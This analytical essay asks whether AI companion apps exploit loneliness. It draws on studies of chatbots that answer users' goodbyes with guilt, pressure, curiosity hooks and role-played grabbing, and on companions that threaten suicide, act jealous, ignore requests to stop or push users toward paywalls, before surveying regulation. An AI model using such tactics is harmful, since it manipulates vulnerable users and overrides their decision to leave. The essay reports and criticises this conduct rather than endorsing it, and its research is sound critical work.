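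Philosophers disagree about why exploitation is wrong. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book shaped the modern debate, compared the price paid with the price in a competitive market, where no seller could profit from one buyer's emergency. Robert Goodin argued that people who have others at their mercy ought to protect them, so taking advantage of their vulnerability can be wrong even at a normal price. Ferguson argues in *Exploitation's grounding problem* that the common view that unfairness makes exploitation wrong is untenable.

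By the market test, most companion apps don't seem very exploitative. *Cruel companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that these apps earn about $0.03 in subscriptions per hour of use. At that rate, someone who used an app for two hours every night would pay about $22 a year. Some people pay far more, as Ayrin did for ChatGPT, but lonely subscribers usually pay the same monthly price as everyone else. They mostly stand to lose time, sleep and other people's company, so critics have a stronger case if they use accounts of exploitation based on vulnerability.

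Unfairness need not involve money, though. In the earlier example of the hard-to-leave companion, the lonely man still benefited, but the company had sacrificed a third of that benefit to keep him using it longer. A defender could reply that the company had no duty to offer him a companion, so it cannot wrong him by offering one that helps. But that argument would also excuse the merchant, who had no duty to carry anchors.

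### Influence people can and cannot see

Companies can also take advantage of people by manipulating them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This fits a chatbot whose maker has trained it, without telling users, to end each reply in whatever way keeps people typing. It fits less well when a chatbot begs the user to stay, because the purpose of the begging is obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises the same difficulty about guilt trips and nagging, which people ordinarily call manipulative although they are easy to notice.

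Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. Hardly any chatbot reply would meet that standard, since the user reads it and then decides what to do. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion, and the begging chatbot does apply pressure. Still others define it as careless influence, which means trying to get a result without caring whether the other person gets good reasons for it. That would cover a company that rewards longer conversations without asking why they got longer.

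A chatbot has to answer a goodbye somehow, and any answer will influence the user, but this does not justify every kind of influence a company might choose. Defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes to how people see their options, sometimes argue that influence is unavoidable. In response, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the closing doors.

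### Four ways to profit from a want

Suppose a lorry driver sleeps in his cab five nights a week and talks to an AI companion in the evenings. If he already wanted someone to talk to, the firm that sells the companion is meeting that want, much as a late-night radio station does. This is ordinary trade, and a critic who objects to it has to object to the product itself.

If a user installed an app to settle a bet about football and came to want its companionship after weeks of warm replies, the developer created that desire. This is often harmless, as when a good piano teacher makes a student want to play. It is more suspect if the desire depends on a false belief, or if it keeps growing while the benefit shrinks, as seemed to happen with personal conversations in the month-long British trial.

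A company can earn money from lonely people without exploiting a weakness, just as a pharmacy can earn money from people with headaches. The company would exploit the driver's loneliness if it charged him more, or gave him less, because of it. If its app detected that he felt worst on Sunday nights and offered him a paid voice message then, the company would be acting like Locke's merchant.

The remaining case is overriding a user's decision to leave. The driver says goodnight because he has to be on the road at five, and the app replies in a way that keeps him talking. Outsiders can detect this more easily than anything else on the list because the driver has just told the app what he wants, so they do not have to work out what he would want on reflection.

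### How companions answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when users say goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of chats, people did so in about 12% to 23% of conversations, and the rate was over half among some of the longest conversations.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. They counted as manipulative 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI, 13.5% from Chai and none from Flourish.

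The five apps other than Flourish replied manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of goodbyes. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, which still circulates. Excluding Flourish does not explain the drop, since including it would lower the average further, to 31%. If people say goodbye on these apps as often as in the three collections, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply.

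Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion can let people leave, but is weaker evidence that profit explains the other apps' behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a few of those may be possessive by design. And Chai, which had openly trained its chatbots to keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the five.

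To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

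| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
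| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The headline figure that these tactics raise engagement "up to 14×" comes from the companion hinting that it had one more thing to say. The ratio is so large because hardly anyone replies to a friendly farewell. The hint kept people for about 80 extra seconds, and some of the extra messages were almost automatic, since the natural reply is to ask what the thing is.

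Why people stayed is more worrying than how long they stayed. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies, but enjoyment explained neither. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who received the hint were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale than those who received a plain goodbye, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen.

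De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person answered politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these replies, although many came from people trying to leave.

The participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, and most of them probably had nowhere else to be, so the experiment does not quite show a companion overriding anyone's decision to leave. Real users might be harder to keep in the conversation if they had somewhere to be, or easier if they had talked to the same companion every night for a year.

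### What users punish

Defenders can say that the market will deal with such tactics because users who feel manipulated will quit. The last column of the table supports this argument for the crude tactics. People were much more likely to say they would leave an app after the companion grabbed their arm or claimed to need them.

However, the hint kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit. They rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply but apparently did not mind much. The comparison may make the hint look better than it is, since the neutral reply in this experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which might have put people off. According to a summary of the research in Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity holds people less easily when they perceive manipulative intent, so users have some defence. Even so, a company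 that chose replies by testing how many users came back would probably drop the pleading and keep the hint.

### Quarrels, jealousy and a paywall

A companion has more opportunities to exploit a user during a long relationship than at a single goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) analyzed how chatbots behaved towards 16 young adults who had dated them. These appear to be the same people whose mixed feelings about AI romance Chen and Hiniker described elsewhere.

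One woman's companion on Character.AI became controlling, criticized her clothes and threatened suicide when she tried to break up with him. Another woman's companion sent her notifications while she was visiting her human boyfriend, asking why she was with someone else. A third woman's companion kept picking fights and blocking her. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

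In this evidence, the quarrels that ended at a paywall come closest to Locke's anchor. The woman urgently wanted to repair the relationship, and the price appeared at that moment. Chen and Hiniker call such designs relationship-based deceptive patterns, features that exploit the impulse to build and maintain relationships so that users serve the product's interests instead of their own.

Chen and Hiniker's category is probably too broad. It includes a chatbot that told a student to enjoy his day and report back in the evening, which many parents also do. One companion that they describe as encouraging reliance also agreed that its user should go out and talk to people. They say throughout that companies "design" these behaviours, but chats and interviews don't show why a chatbot wrote what it did. For example, another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing him on a mentally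 ill man in a novel. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which chats to share, so dramatic episodes may be overrepresented.

### Consent and make-believe

Many users want some of this behaviour. People write jealous characters on purpose, and one of Chen and Hiniker's participants moved between apps looking for more explicit pictures. A company can fairly say that these adults consented, and that a fictional boyfriend's plea is part of the story they chose.

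The defence works only as long as users can withdraw their consent. Staying in character does not excuse a companion that obstructs a user who wants to stop. One woman told her companion that she disliked how he turned every subject to sex, and he answered that it was part of his nature. Another told hers to stop, and he apologized and then started again. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was trying to end the story, and she said the threat scared her although she knew he was not real.

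A reasonable rule would let a companion act as jealous as its user likes until the user says, outside the story, that they want it to stop or want to leave. Companies would have to train their chatbots to recognize when a user is speaking outside the story. This will sometimes be hard, but a chatbot that ignores a plain request twice has clearly broken the rule.

Users may also benefit enough to think the deal is fair. One of the 16, who is autistic, paid $40 for a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had a family who disliked it. He said this helped his mental health and was worth the money. The companion's past is invented, but he knows he is talking to software and the price is modest. The company does not seem to have exploited him, but that would change if it later used his attachment against him, for instance by charging him to keep the companion's memory.

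### Making money from loneliness

Muldoon and Parke argue more broadly that companion apps turn loneliness into revenue, and that companies therefore profit from prolonging the problem they claim to solve. They call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox and describe three ways it can work. Constant affirmation makes users want the app more. The company can change the companion at will, while only the user can get hurt. And the app can replace the human relationships that would have made it unnecessary.

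Muldoon and Parke think public services have left a gap by investing less in mental health care and community life, and that companies now sell individuals a private substitute. This is a claim about structural exploitation, in which the rules of a system unfairly favour one group even if no single sale is unfair. They also give examples of more unscrupulous conduct. Luka has aimed Replika advertisements at lonely men and at people who suffered childhood trauma. Some users of companion apps received a locked voice message, with a note calling it intimate, and had to pay to hear it.

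Companion companies probably do have an incentive to keep users lonely, since Reddit accounts of quitting suggest that some customers leave when their lives improve. That doesn't prove the companies act on it. Dentists would also earn less if everyone had perfect teeth, but professional duties help to keep them honest, as do patients who can tell whether a tooth still hurts. Companion companies have no comparable professional code, and their customers find it harder to tell whether they are becoming lonelier.

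Muldoon and Parke offer little evidence that companies act on this incentive. Their argument that companions displace human relationships depends on a link that has looked weak in studies of typical users, though they accept that the pattern does not affect everyone. They also leave out general-purpose chatbots, whose makers have different incentives, so their argument does not directly apply to the products most people use for company.

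### When nobody meant it

De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the farewell tactics came from training, from developers' instructions or from something nobody planned. Human writing contains many examples of people pleading with a departing lover, and a model trained on it might imitate them without being rewarded for doing so. It may seem odd to say that the company exploited anyone if it never intended the pleading.

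A landlord whose faulty meter overcharges his tenants is in a similar position. He owes them money from the first wrong bill, but he has not yet exploited them. If a tenant shows him the fault and he leaves it unfixed because he likes the extra income, he is taking unfair advantage, even though he never tampered with the meter. Since the farewell study, companion companies have known what to look for. A company could run the same test on its own app in an afternoon, so ignorance becomes a weaker excuse with each new version.

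This also means that the chatbot, like the meter, doesn't need to intend anything for users to be exploited. The company benefits and can change the product, so it is the right target for the accusation.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to banning exploitation by name. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely.

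De Freitas and colleagues argue that the farewell tactics match the Act's language about subliminal techniques. This is doubtful, since users can read the plea. The Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative" fits better, but 80 extra seconds of chat is not significant harm, and the Act does not list loneliness as a vulnerability. Its preamble does recognize harms that accumulate over time, so a regulator could in principle act against a companion that slowly made people dependent. The regulator would have to prove that the companion caused the harm, and the existing trials would do little to show that.

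American law concentrates on emergencies and children. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counted 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. New York's law requires companion operators to make reasonable efforts to detect and address users' suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol to keep companions from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators who know that a user is a minor must also block sexually explicit material, disclose that the chatbot is not human, and suggest a break every three hours. Several other states have used SB 243 as a model.

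A teenager who talks to a companion for two hours every night would never see a reminder that appears after three hours, and SB 243 does not require one for adults. The disclosure rule also gives most companion users no new information. Lawmakers focus on minors for political as well as moral reasons. A White House order in 2025 discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved a bill with break reminders and crisis resources for minors.

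Many of these laws have another gap in their definitions, which cover "companion" chatbots but exempt products such as video game characters and smart speakers. JCOTS warns that the exemptions in California's law and similar laws modeled on it may also exempt mainstream chatbot providers. It recommends regulating any chatbot capable of emotional conversation, which makes sense because many people seek company from ChatGPT.

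### Inquiries and lawsuits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and others to explain how they check the safety of chatbots that act as companions. The orders are not accusations of lawbreaking. FTC staff have defined dark patterns, or manipulative designs, partly by whether they subvert or impair consumers' autonomy. A companion that tries to keep users talking when they say goodbye could meet that definition even without proof of significant harm.

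The private lawsuits mostly concern deaths. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle her case and several others. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. Such cases can force companies to handle crises better, but a man who has spent three years talking to a chatbot instead of looking for friends would struggle to prove in court what he had lost and who was responsible.

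State officials have also sued AI companies. According to JCOTS, Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry, and Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly leading consumers to credit ChatGPT with clinical expertise. Those suits concern false credentials. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, filed in January, is closer to the charge of exploitation because it alleges that the company used deceptive and addictive design to hook minors. Companies may contest some of these rules and suits by arguing that the First Amendment protects what chatbots write, or users' right to read it.

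### Rules for slow dependence

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would forbid providers of human-like AI services from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would also have to assess how dependent users are becoming, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave an emotional companion without obstruction.

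One of two bills introduced in Virginia in 2026 took a similar approach. It would have required operators to identify when a user of any age was becoming emotionally dependent and take steps to reduce the risk, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. Legislators sent both bills to the Joint Commission on Technology and Science for study instead of passing them.

Operators cannot meet a duty to detect dependence without a reliable way to measure it, and researchers do not have one. In the British trial, about a fifth of those who used a deliberately cold model still showed the trial's sign of dependence. An operator that relied on such a measure would warn many people who had no problem. It would also have to monitor its users' feelings closely, which would show it who would pay most to keep their companion.

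JCOTS recommends design rules that avoid this difficulty. Operators would show people how long they had spent, offer a less flattering and less human-sounding model by default, and let adults switch on romance. They would also provide a "friction-free exit", so that leaving a chat or deleting an account was never harder than staying. An inspector could check the exit rule by sending a few hundred goodbye messages, without having to decide which users were dependent. The rule would not help someone who never tries to leave, but they might at least learn from the usage summary how many hours they had spent.
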